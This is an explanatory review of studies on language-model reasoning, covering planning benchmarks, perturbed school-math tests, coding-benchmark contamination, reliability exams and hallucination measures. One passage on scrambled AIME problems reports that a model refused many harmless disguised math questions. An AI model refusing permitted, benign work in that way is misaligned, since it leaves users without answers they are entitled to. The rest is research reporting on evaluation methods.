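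Without long reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong about 4% of the time when the chain had one link, 58% with two and 85% with three. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be wrong only half the time, so the model must usually have answered "no" when there was no direct link. With reasoning mode on, its error rate was about 1% even in the hardest setting with 144 variables. GPT-5-mini did equally well, and an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 was wrong 3.4% of the time.

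These results contradict any general claim that reasoning models can't combine steps. But DeepSeek-R1's error rate still rose from 0.04% on chains of three links to 0.78% on chains of seven, roughly doubling with each added link. It also did worse when it answered ten questions about the same list in one conversation than when each question came with a new list.

Seven links is also a short chain compared with the 255 moves of an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. Much of the difficulty is finding the right links in a list, which contains roughly 70 to 360 equalities in the hardest settings. The study is good evidence that newer models can search such a list reliably, but weaker evidence about how they handle very long chains.

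### From "can't plan" to matching planning software

Planning research has the longest record of testing successive generations of models on the same kind of task. A planning problem specifies a starting position, a goal, and the conditions and effects of each action. The solver must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Specialized programs called classical planners have solved such problems for decades by searching through possible actions.

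From 2022 to 2024, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested language models on planning problems and found that the models could not plan reliably. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts these tests, which covered models from GPT-3 to the early reasoning models. In 2024 Kambhampati's team argued that language models could help a planner by suggesting ideas but could not produce correct plans by themselves.

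The problems in these tests were often small. In PlanBench, the main collection, Blocks World problems had at most 5 blocks, and the shortest solutions took at most 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder ones, with up to 477 blocks. They generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, based on an international planning competition, and have since added newer models to the study. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. In a second version of each problem, they replaced all the meaningful names with random strings, so that a model could not rely on the meanings of words like "truck" or "stack".

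| Solver | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more problems than the planner, which had 30 minutes per problem. Random names reduced the number Gemini solved by only 14, from 245 to 231. In its reasoning traces, it often recognized the disguised problem in four of the eight kinds, for example identifying a box-pushing puzzle from its structure. Recognition doesn't explain the small drop, because the net loss was seven problems in the four kinds it recognized and seven in the four it never did.

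The old conclusion that language models can't plan was therefore fair for the models of the time, but it did not hold for later ones. The improvement is uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems of one kind, whose solutions are repetitive, but only 15 of 45 in Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The best planner solved 22 of the Sokoban problems. The planners also typically solve a problem within seconds on a single processor core, whereas the models need large clusters of specialized chips.

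### Perfect plans, then none

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, looked for the point where Gemini 3 Pro fails on Blocks World. In their problems, a few target blocks lie buried in tall towers. The model must dig them out and stack them in a given order. Moving a block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down, and the first target block can stay where it is. The shortest plan therefore takes

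2 × (blocks on top of the targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

actions. In the smallest problem of the main series, one target has seven blocks on top of it and the other has three, so the shortest plan takes 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

The main series contains 33 problems of increasing size. Gemini solved the first 15, each with the shortest possible plan. The largest of these had 46 towers with more than a thousand blocks and took 422 actions. Of the 18 larger problems, it solved only one.

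That is still a collapse, as abrupt as those Apple found, but it comes at a far larger size than the 30 or so blocks at which the models Apple tested failed. The comparison is rough, because most of the blocks in the newer problems never have to move and the table has unlimited space. In Apple's version, the solver had to rearrange every block with only one spare stack.

Five of Gemini's 17 failed plans in this series had the right number of actions. In those cases, it had probably found the right method but made a mistake in carrying it out. Gemini also did not reason less on harder problems. Successful attempts used about 47 reasoning tokens per action regardless of problem size, and failed attempts tended to use many tokens. The shrinking reasoning traces that Shojaee and colleagues reported are therefore not a general feature of reasoning models near their limit.

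Gemini did less well in two other series, solving 14 of 43 problems with many targets and 13 of 48 with very tall towers. (The main text gives a success rate of about 58% on the many-target problems, but the appendix lists only 14 valid plans.) Bohnet and colleagues emphasize that Gemini outperformed classical planners, but they gave the planners only 60 seconds per problem. A short program written for these problems would solve them all by clearing each target and stacking the targets in order.

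The researchers also restated the problems as operations on an abstract network, with no mention of blocks or towers. Gemini solved 14 of the 33 problems in the main series in this form. It failed the smallest, which takes 22 actions, but solved the largest, which takes 1,284. That pattern is consistent with unreliable execution but not with a fixed limit on plan length.

### Knowing the next move and knowing what is possible

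Models may improve faster at some parts of planning than at others. Huang and colleagues tested open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions of eight types. Some questions were about a single action, such as whether the rules allow it now or what it would change. Others were about the whole problem, such as whether any sequence of actions could reach a given position.

The researchers then looked for the simplest statistical model that could account for the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best one gave each language model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two matching difficulties, b₁ and b₂:

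chance of a correct answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. With probabilities of 95% and 20%, the chance of a correct answer is 19%. A version that added the abilities, so that one could offset the other, fit the data less well.

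Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability, which mattered most for questions about single actions, but hardly improved the second, which mattered most for questions about what is reachable. Letting models keep notes in files while they searched didn't help most of them. This may be partly because questions about what is reachable are inherently harder. A solver can check whether an action is legal by looking at the current position, but showing that a position is unreachable may require ruling out every possible plan.

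The finding fits Gemini's poor results on Sokoban, where a player has to foresee dead ends. But the models in this study were much smaller than the leading ones, so the finding doesn't show that the largest models have the same weakness.

### Does a model with a code interpreter count as reasoning?

In the hidden-formula test, allowing code raised accuracy at depth 127 from 3% to nearly 100%, which makes Apple's decision to exclude tools look more important than it did in 2025.

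One argument for counting the combined system is that the interpreter only runs the program. The model has to understand the problem, choose a method, write the program correctly and interpret its output. Apple's objection that such a program may come from memory is weaker here because the formulas are random, though models may well have seen similar methods for canceling known terms. Success also depends partly on the model, since the smaller Qwen3 model needed more attempts than the larger one with the same interpreter. And people who solve a hard problem with a computer still get credit for reasoning.

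The argument against is that the interpreter does the part that the model can't. When Koplow and colleagues switched off execution, the small models could not follow programs they had just written. Success with code is therefore poor evidence that a model can work through a long argument correctly in its own text. That matters for work that is hard to turn into a program, such as tracing the consequences of one clause through a long contract, where each step requires interpreting language. Koplow and colleagues did not test such work, and they note that which tools help will depend on the task.

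Both arguments are sound, but tests without tools measure what a neural network can work out by writing text, while tests with tools measure what an AI system can do for a user.

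## Do high scores survive when familiar questions are changed?

The strongest models score nearly as high on school math when researchers change the names and numbers in well-known questions, but many smaller models lose several points. Scores on public coding tests may fall by a tenth or more when researchers leave out tasks that models could have memorized.

Some tests keep the logic of a familiar question but change something else, such as the names, the numbers or an irrelevant detail. Researchers then compare scores on the original and changed questions. A model that worked out the original answer should also solve the new version, but a model that remembered the answer may not.

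A lower score doesn't prove that a model relied on memory, though. New wording can confuse a model that never saw the original question. The changed question may also be harder, for example because its numbers are larger. On a small test, the difference may be due to chance. Most disputes about these tests are over which explanation is right.

### New numbers in old questions

GSM8K, a test from 2021, contains over 8,000 school math questions that require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 of these questions into templates. Most of the team worked at Apple, and Iman Mirzadeh was later a lead author on "The Illusion of Thinking".

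In one of the original questions, a collection of 62 toys contains 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The number of balls is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. The template replaces the names and numbers with variables and sets a range for each. One possible variant has 40 blocks, 75 stuffed animals, 60 rings and 300 toys in all, and the same steps give 300 − (40 + 75 + 60) = 125 balls.

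The researchers generated 50 variants of each question, which made 50 tests of 100 questions, and gave the tests to 25 models. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 after that, so an hour costs $31. If the price falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the hour costs $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 reduces that to $18. Another version, GSM-NoOp, adds a detail that doesn't affect the answer.

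| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had little effect on scores, but changing the numbers lowered them more. Scores also varied among the 50 tests, with a gap between the best and worst of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

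The extra conditions are weak evidence for this, since they make a question harder for anyone. The early reasoning model o1-preview lost only two points on them.

### Is the drop larger than chance?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argued that the variation among the 50 tests was unsurprising. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its score is

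√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points

Scores from 72 to 88 would then be normal, so a gap of 12 to 15 points between the best and worst of 50 tests needs no special explanation.

Ivanova and colleagues also compared each model's average scores and found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse with new names and numbers, while one did significantly better. When they took one model from each of seven families, they found weak evidence of an overall decline.

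The other 21 models may also have lost accuracy, because such a test, with only 100 original questions, will usually miss a drop of less than about seven points in a model that scores 85%. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used a better method that compares each question with its own variants. They tested 20 of the original models and found significant changes in 8, before correcting for the number of tests.

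Both teams noticed that the new questions had larger numbers. In the toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500, which excludes the original 62. Ivanova and colleagues used separate addition tests to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall, but the estimate covers only one template.

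Długosz and colleagues found the same shift toward larger numbers across the whole set of questions. After they accounted for this shift, the change in scores was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Phi-2's decline was also no longer significant when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. They tested no models above 30 billion parameters and none released after the original paper.

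Arithmetic errors probably don't explain the whole drop in scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the individual calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on the original questions and 98.3% on the new ones. If each question took four calculations, that difference would lower the model's score by about two points, but the score fell by eight.

In a revision of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a solver who truly understood a question would answer every version correctly, so any variation is informative. They conceded that the declines are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. Their standard suits an ideal reasoner, but a person who understands a question and occasionally slips would also fail it.

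### Fresh questions of the same kind

Writing new questions avoids some of these problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 questions in the style of GSM8K without help from AI. The new test, GSM1k, matches GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

The researchers also checked that the new questions were no harder than the old ones. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new questions, compared with 4.1 old ones. When shown one new question among four old ones, people picked it out 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing.

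The most affected models scored about 8% lower on the new questions. Models in the Phi and Mistral families consistently lost accuracy, while the strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lost little or none. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorized the test. Despite a 6% drop, Phi-2 still solved over half of the new questions.

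The strongest models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been able to solve the questions whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favor the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, the same contamination inflates a weak model's score more than a strong one's.

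### Newer models and new stories

In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models from 2025 on the GSM-Symbolic questions. They also used language models to rewrite the stories while keeping the original calculation and answer, for example by changing a spreading plague to a spreading rumor. Human reviewers checked every rewritten question. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with GSM8K, in percentage points.

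| Model | Paraphrase | New names and numbers | New story | New names, numbers and story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.2 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −8.7 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | −0.1 | −1.3 | −2.6 | −7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.8 | −0.9 | −3.5 | −6.7 |

The losses in the last two columns are hard to interpret because of how the researchers selected the questions. They gave each rewritten question to three other models, including GPT-4o. When all three solved a question, the researchers kept it only if its similarity to the original fell within a middle range. This removed many easy questions from the new test but none from the old one. The size of the drop depends heavily on this filter. Under the strictest setting, which removed every question that all three models solved, the average loss on the combined changes reached about 28%. The column for new names and numbers alone doesn't have this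 problem.

### An irrelevant detail

GSM-NoOp produced by far the largest losses in Apple's study. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Another question gave the current prices of some school supplies and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year. The supplies cost $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Eight worked examples of the same question, with different numbers and no irrelevant detail, generally made little difference for the models tested with them. Ivanova and colleagues agreed that every model did significantly worse on these questions.

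*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) challenges this result. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the paper used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. Models lost about as much accuracy as in the original study, but many of the added details were arguably relevant. One added detail was that three of a player's baskets were later found to be worth two points rather than three.

GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 details as truly irrelevant. On questions with those details, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, a loss not statistically distinguishable from zero. The rerun used the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple's paper appeared, so the smaller loss must come mainly from the choice of questions, not from progress in the models.

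But using a language model to decide which details were irrelevant may have removed the very questions that mislead language models. Ambiguity also doesn't excuse every error in the original study, since small kiwis still count towards the total and last year's prices don't affect what someone pays today. People would need to review Apple's questions to establish how many were fair.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 original questions. The stronger models handled most changes to wording and format, but did much worse when a question had an impossible premise and they should have declined to answer. Training on exam questions may explain both this weakness and the errors about kiwis and prices, because nearly every detail in an exam question matters and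 an answer always exists.

### Alice's brother and unfamiliar rules

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues had earlier tested models on a short, easy question in *Alice in Wonderland* (2024). They told the models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. GPT-4o was right 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%, but most models scored below 20%.

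GPT-4 nearly always failed when Alice had four sisters and one brother, but nearly always succeeded when those numbers were swapped. Both versions use only the numbers one and four, so larger numbers can't explain the difference. The models tested could also correctly answer how many siblings Alice had or how many girls there were in total, so they understood the family relationships and could do the arithmetic.

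Early reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini still gave inconsistent results on versions of this problem. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that reasoning models did much better overall, and that mid-sized ones beat the largest non-reasoning models. But the accuracy of models trained to reason on another model's traces still varied widely when the numbers in the problem changed.

Whether a model uses extended reasoning may matter as much as its age. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models without extended reasoning, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that they responded to how a problem looked rather than to what it required. These results are weak evidence of how the same models would perform with reasoning switched on.

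Researchers have also changed the rules of familiar tasks. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked models to do tasks such as arithmetic in an unusual number base. In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100, because each column carries at nine instead of ten. Models did substantially worse after the change, even when a separate check showed that they understood the rules, but they usually still did better than chance. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), which counts 11 such tasks, concludes that the models had some abstract ability but often relied on narrow procedures.

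No one appears to have repeated this study on reasoning models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence is Corrêa and colleagues' planning test, which replaced names with random ones, an easier change to handle than new rules. This cut the number of problems solved by 41% for DeepSeek-R1 but only 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Scrambled competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to harder math by disguising the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some versions insert "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others reverse the words, write the text in a zigzag across a grid, or alternate the letters of two different problems. The prompt always explains how to recover the original.

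Disguising the problems lowered accuracy only slightly for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but average accuracy fell by up to 54% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the disguised problems, and those refusals don't show whether it could have solved them.

The test measures unscrambling as well as math. Models process text as tokens rather than letters, so rearranged letters are especially hard for them. Unscrambling also used up part of the 32,000-token budget. The open-weight models' large drops in score are therefore weak evidence that they can't do the math.

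The resilience of GPT-5.4 and Gemini doesn't rule out contamination either. Once a model has unscrambled a problem, it has the original wording and can recall a solution from its training data. Changing the numbers is a better test of memorization because the old answer is then wrong.

In a second experiment, models solved several ordinary AIME problems in one response. The open-weight models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem as more problems came before it. This fits the evidence that errors build up over a long text even when the problems in it are not disguised.

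### Bug fixes that models may have seen

Contamination is a more serious problem in coding benchmarks. In SWE-bench, a model has to fix a real bug in a public software project, working from the bug report, and automatic tests check the result. People have reviewed the tasks in the best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, but the bug reports, fixes and tests were all public before many current models were trained.

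*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarizes several earlier audits. In one, about a third of successful fixes were for bugs whose reports or comments already contained the solution. In another, models named the relevant files up to 76% of the time for tasks in the benchmark and up to 53% for tasks outside it. The gap suggests that models had seen the benchmark's projects more often, but the 53% shows they can often guess a file name without having seen the task.

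*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which each model received only a task's identification number and a few pieces of the bug report, with no access to the code. Every model showed signs of having seen more than 65% of the tasks. That figure can include tasks for which a model named only the right file or function, which it might have guessed. The stronger evidence is that every model recalled specific parts of the fix or the tests for more than 18% of the tasks.

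Like other measures of exposure, these percentages don't show how much of a score comes from memory. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimates this by removing contaminated tasks and recalculating the scores of the ten best systems. On SWE-bench Verified, scores fell by up to 11.8%, which would lower a score of 75% to about 66%. The drop was more than 20% on tasks that take a person one to four hours, but less than 10% on shorter ones.

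On Multi-SWE-bench, a similar but generally harder test, scores fell by up to 55.9% after tasks were removed. The systems on its leaderboard used older models, so the drop fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that contamination matters more when a model is weak relative to the task. But the removed tasks may also have been easier for other reasons, in which case these figures overstate the effect of memorization.

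Other benchmark flaws lower scores. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed and blamed faulty tests for 59.4% of the failures, according to *Cross-Context Verification*. OpenAI has since stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic excluded tasks with signs of memorization from the headline scores it reported for Claude Opus 4.7.

*SWE Atlas* also introduces a new benchmark, for which experts rewrote the task descriptions. Its creators compared code written by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 with the published solutions and found too little overlap for the models to have copied them word for word. The models could still have memorized the general idea of a fix.

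### Has the gap shrunk?

Even in 2024, the strongest models' scores fell little when researchers changed the names and numbers in school math questions. GPT-4o lost 0.1 points and o1-preview lost 3.3 in Apple's study that year, while GPT-5 lost 1.3 and o3 lost 2.2 in a later study by Singh and colleagues. The studies used different prompts, so these figures don't show a clear trend. The bigger change is among cheaper models. Phi-3-mini and Gemma2-9b-it lost about four and eight points in 2024, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost only 0.5 in the later study.

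The typical loss of one to three points is small compared with a score above 90%, but it can matter to someone who needs reliable answers. If a model gets 97% of the original questions right, a two-point drop raises its error rate from 3% to 5%.

In coding, the best available estimate is that strong systems lose roughly a tenth of their score on SWE-bench Verified when the tasks are changed, and no comparable series of results shows whether that loss is shrinking. Better models depend less on remembered fixes, but each new generation trains on more recent web data, which may contain more discussion of the same tasks.

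## Why do strong models still miss easy questions?

Strong models rarely miss any one easy question, but they answer some inconsistently, so failures soon appear when every answer has to be right. Most of these failures come from misreading images. On factual questions, some models also guess when they don't know the answer.

Google DeepMind released a test of this kind of reliability in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 short questions that most people can answer. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. In another, it must list the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

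### Sixteen right answers

The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The exam therefore combines repeated attempts, as in τ-bench, with altered questions, as in GSM-Symbolic. The models could not search the web or run code.

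Kelly and colleagues compare two scores. Family pass@4 measures peak ability, which is whether a model can solve a family at least once in four attempts. Family pass^4 measures reliability, and a model gets credit only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt and scored 100% on family pass@4, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 score, 92.4%. Faisal reports 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model.

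A single mistake can sharply lower the stricter score. The researchers sampled six answers to each question. Under the usual formula for pass^k, a question with five right answers out of six scores C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15. If the exam uses that formula, one mistake among a family's 24 answers cuts the family's score from 100% to 33%.

### How much of the gap is arithmetic?

If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of answering one question correctly four times is 0.97⁴, or 89%. Its chance of getting all 16 answers in a family right is 0.97¹⁶, or 61%.

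If mistakes were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families, an even larger gap than the one DeepMind found. The top five models did much better than that because their mistakes clustered. At 97% accuracy, a model makes an average of 0.48 mistakes per family. Since only about 14% of families contained any mistakes, those families averaged about 3.4 each, or roughly a fifth of their answers.

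The family score doesn't show whether a model nearly always fails one of the four variants or is slightly unreliable on all of them, so users can't tell from it whether asking again would help.

### Where the mistakes are

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Of all wrong answers, 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and another 23% involved miscounting objects.

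Of the 544 questions, 316 (58%) included images. Judging by the figures, models got these wrong about twice as often as text-only questions, or more, so the larger number of image questions only partly explains why errors were concentrated there. About a quarter of the mistakes had nothing to do with perception. The text-only questions included tasks such as manipulating symbols by a fixed rule while ignoring their meaning, and following formatting instructions that go against a model's usual way of writing.

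Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning improved performance on visual perception far less than on text and symbolic tasks. A likely reason is that a model's written reasoning depends on what the network has already extracted from the image. If the network has merged two mugs into one, reasoning for longer won't separate them. A model that could run code might crop and enlarge part of the picture, but the exam didn't allow this, so its results don't show how well a model with tools would do.

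### How the researchers chose the questions

The exam can't show how often models fail easy questions in general, because DeepMind selected questions that models had missed. The researchers started from social-media posts about embarrassing AI mistakes, identified the skills involved, and wrote new questions to test each one. They then gave every candidate seed question to five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would be surprising.

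This procedure strongly favors questions that give models trouble. If each of the five models failed a question 20% of the time, the question would have a 99% chance of passing the filter. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance would be 18%. Questions that models always answer correctly, which may be the great majority of easy questions, could never pass.

The filter also makes it harder to compare companies. The panel had two models each from Google and Anthropic but only one from OpenAI, so the selected questions may expose more of the weaknesses that Google's and Anthropic's models share with their successors. This may have helped Astra, but it might still have led on a neutral set of questions.

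More surprisingly, Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the 96% to 98% of the top five models. The selection even favored people, since a seed question stayed in the exam only if at least three of the four raters answered it correctly. People's mistakes may have been lapses of attention, and no one seems to have reported how often a person gets all 16 answers in a family right. Without that figure, the exam shows that models are inconsistent, but not that they are less consistent than people.

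### Defining a concept but misapplying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models can explain a concept correctly and still fail to apply it, which is unusual in people. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognized that the word didn't rhyme.

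Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions, which the paper calls a keystone set, can therefore be enough to rule out all the usual human misunderstandings. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but misjudges other statements about the concept or examples of it. Such a model can pass an exam written for people without understanding the concept, so the exam is a poor test of it.

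To measure how common this is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could also classify examples, write new ones under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

The paper doubles the classification error rate so that random guessing scores 1. Its headline figure of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of answers were wrong. The table gives the undoubled rates for four of the models. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept and then, in a new conversation, judged whether it fit the concept.

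| Model | Wrong classifications | Failed to write a valid example | Failed edits | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |

These are high error rates for models that could state the definitions. Each model's error rate for writing examples is imprecise because it is based on only about 30 responses, but the average across all seven models was 40%.

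It is less clear that the errors show a kind of misunderstanding that people don't have. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people who can define a concept can also apply it, but they did not test a comparison group of people on the tasks. Students often recite the definition of Pareto optimality and then misapply it. In response to the worry that the tasks were too hard, the researchers give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but the examples don't show how common such mistakes were.

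A second objection is that one definition is too little evidence of understanding, even in a person. The researchers therefore also required a model to classify several examples correctly, then tested it on ten more. These requirements improved results only modestly. But a model counted as understanding the concept only if it got all ten right, which a model with 90% accuracy and independent mistakes would do just 35% of the time. The formal definition has the same problem, because a single wrong label makes f different from f*, even if it is a careless slip by someone who understands the concept.

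Mancoridis and colleagues also measured these failures automatically. When a model answered an exam question correctly, they had it write related questions, answer them and grade the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not accept its own answer. Across nine models, the grades were wrong about 31% of the time. They call their figure a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because the method misses cases where a model accepts its own wrong answer. But it is a lower bound on mistakes, some of which may have nothing to do with the concept being tested.

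The results for reasoning models fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with its own examples only 2% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini 1.5%, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 still misapplied many concepts, so longer reasoning may have made it more consistent without making it more accurate. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the study would need to be repeated on current models, with human participants, to show whether the problem persists.

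### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

A model may also miss an easy factual question whose answer it has stored. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts they can't directly*, describes a study by researchers at Google and the Technion, an Israeli university, that separated facts a model hasn't stored from those it has stored but fails to recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could complete the passage where it originally appeared. The model also had to answer questions about the fact in different forms.

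Strong models can miss easy questions because they fail to recall facts they have stored. A model might correctly complete the original sentence about Oasis playing its first show at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked where the band first played. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested, but without reasoning they could not recall 26–34% of those they had stored. Letting them reason first recovered 40–65% of the missing answers. Reasoning about the band's early days in Manchester, for instance, can bring the text closer to the context in which the model learned the club's name.

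This helps explain why a model can answer a question in one wording but not another. Recall also depends on how well known a fact is. Models stored rare facts about as often as well-known ones, but the leading models were over 25% worse at recalling them. A larger model may therefore store more facts and still fail to recall many of them.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

When a model can't recall a fact, the safest response is usually to say so. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they do this with questions that only an expert would be likely to know. The models have no tools, and their instructions are to answer only if confident. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain, the test's "hallucination rate" is

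wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions left unanswered)

Correct answers don't appear in the formula. The rate is therefore the share of questions a model answered wrongly among those it didn't get fully right, which is very different from the share of all its answers that were wrong:

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
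| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

The first two rows are from 2025. The third uses the October 2026 version of the test, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out many that had become too easy, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Fable's accuracy as 79% and its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, as 67. The other two figures in that row are calculated from these. Fable's hallucination rate was about twice Haiku's, but it gave wrong answers to only about half as many questions.

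Excluding partly correct answers, Fable was correct on about 87% of the questions it chose to answer. Some of its mistakes may have been reasonable attempts at questions it expected to get right, but they lower this rate as much as wrong blind guesses do.

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, had the lowest rates, at 4%. They therefore answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly, whatever their accuracy. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the next lowest rate, at 8%. A low rate reflects caution rather than knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

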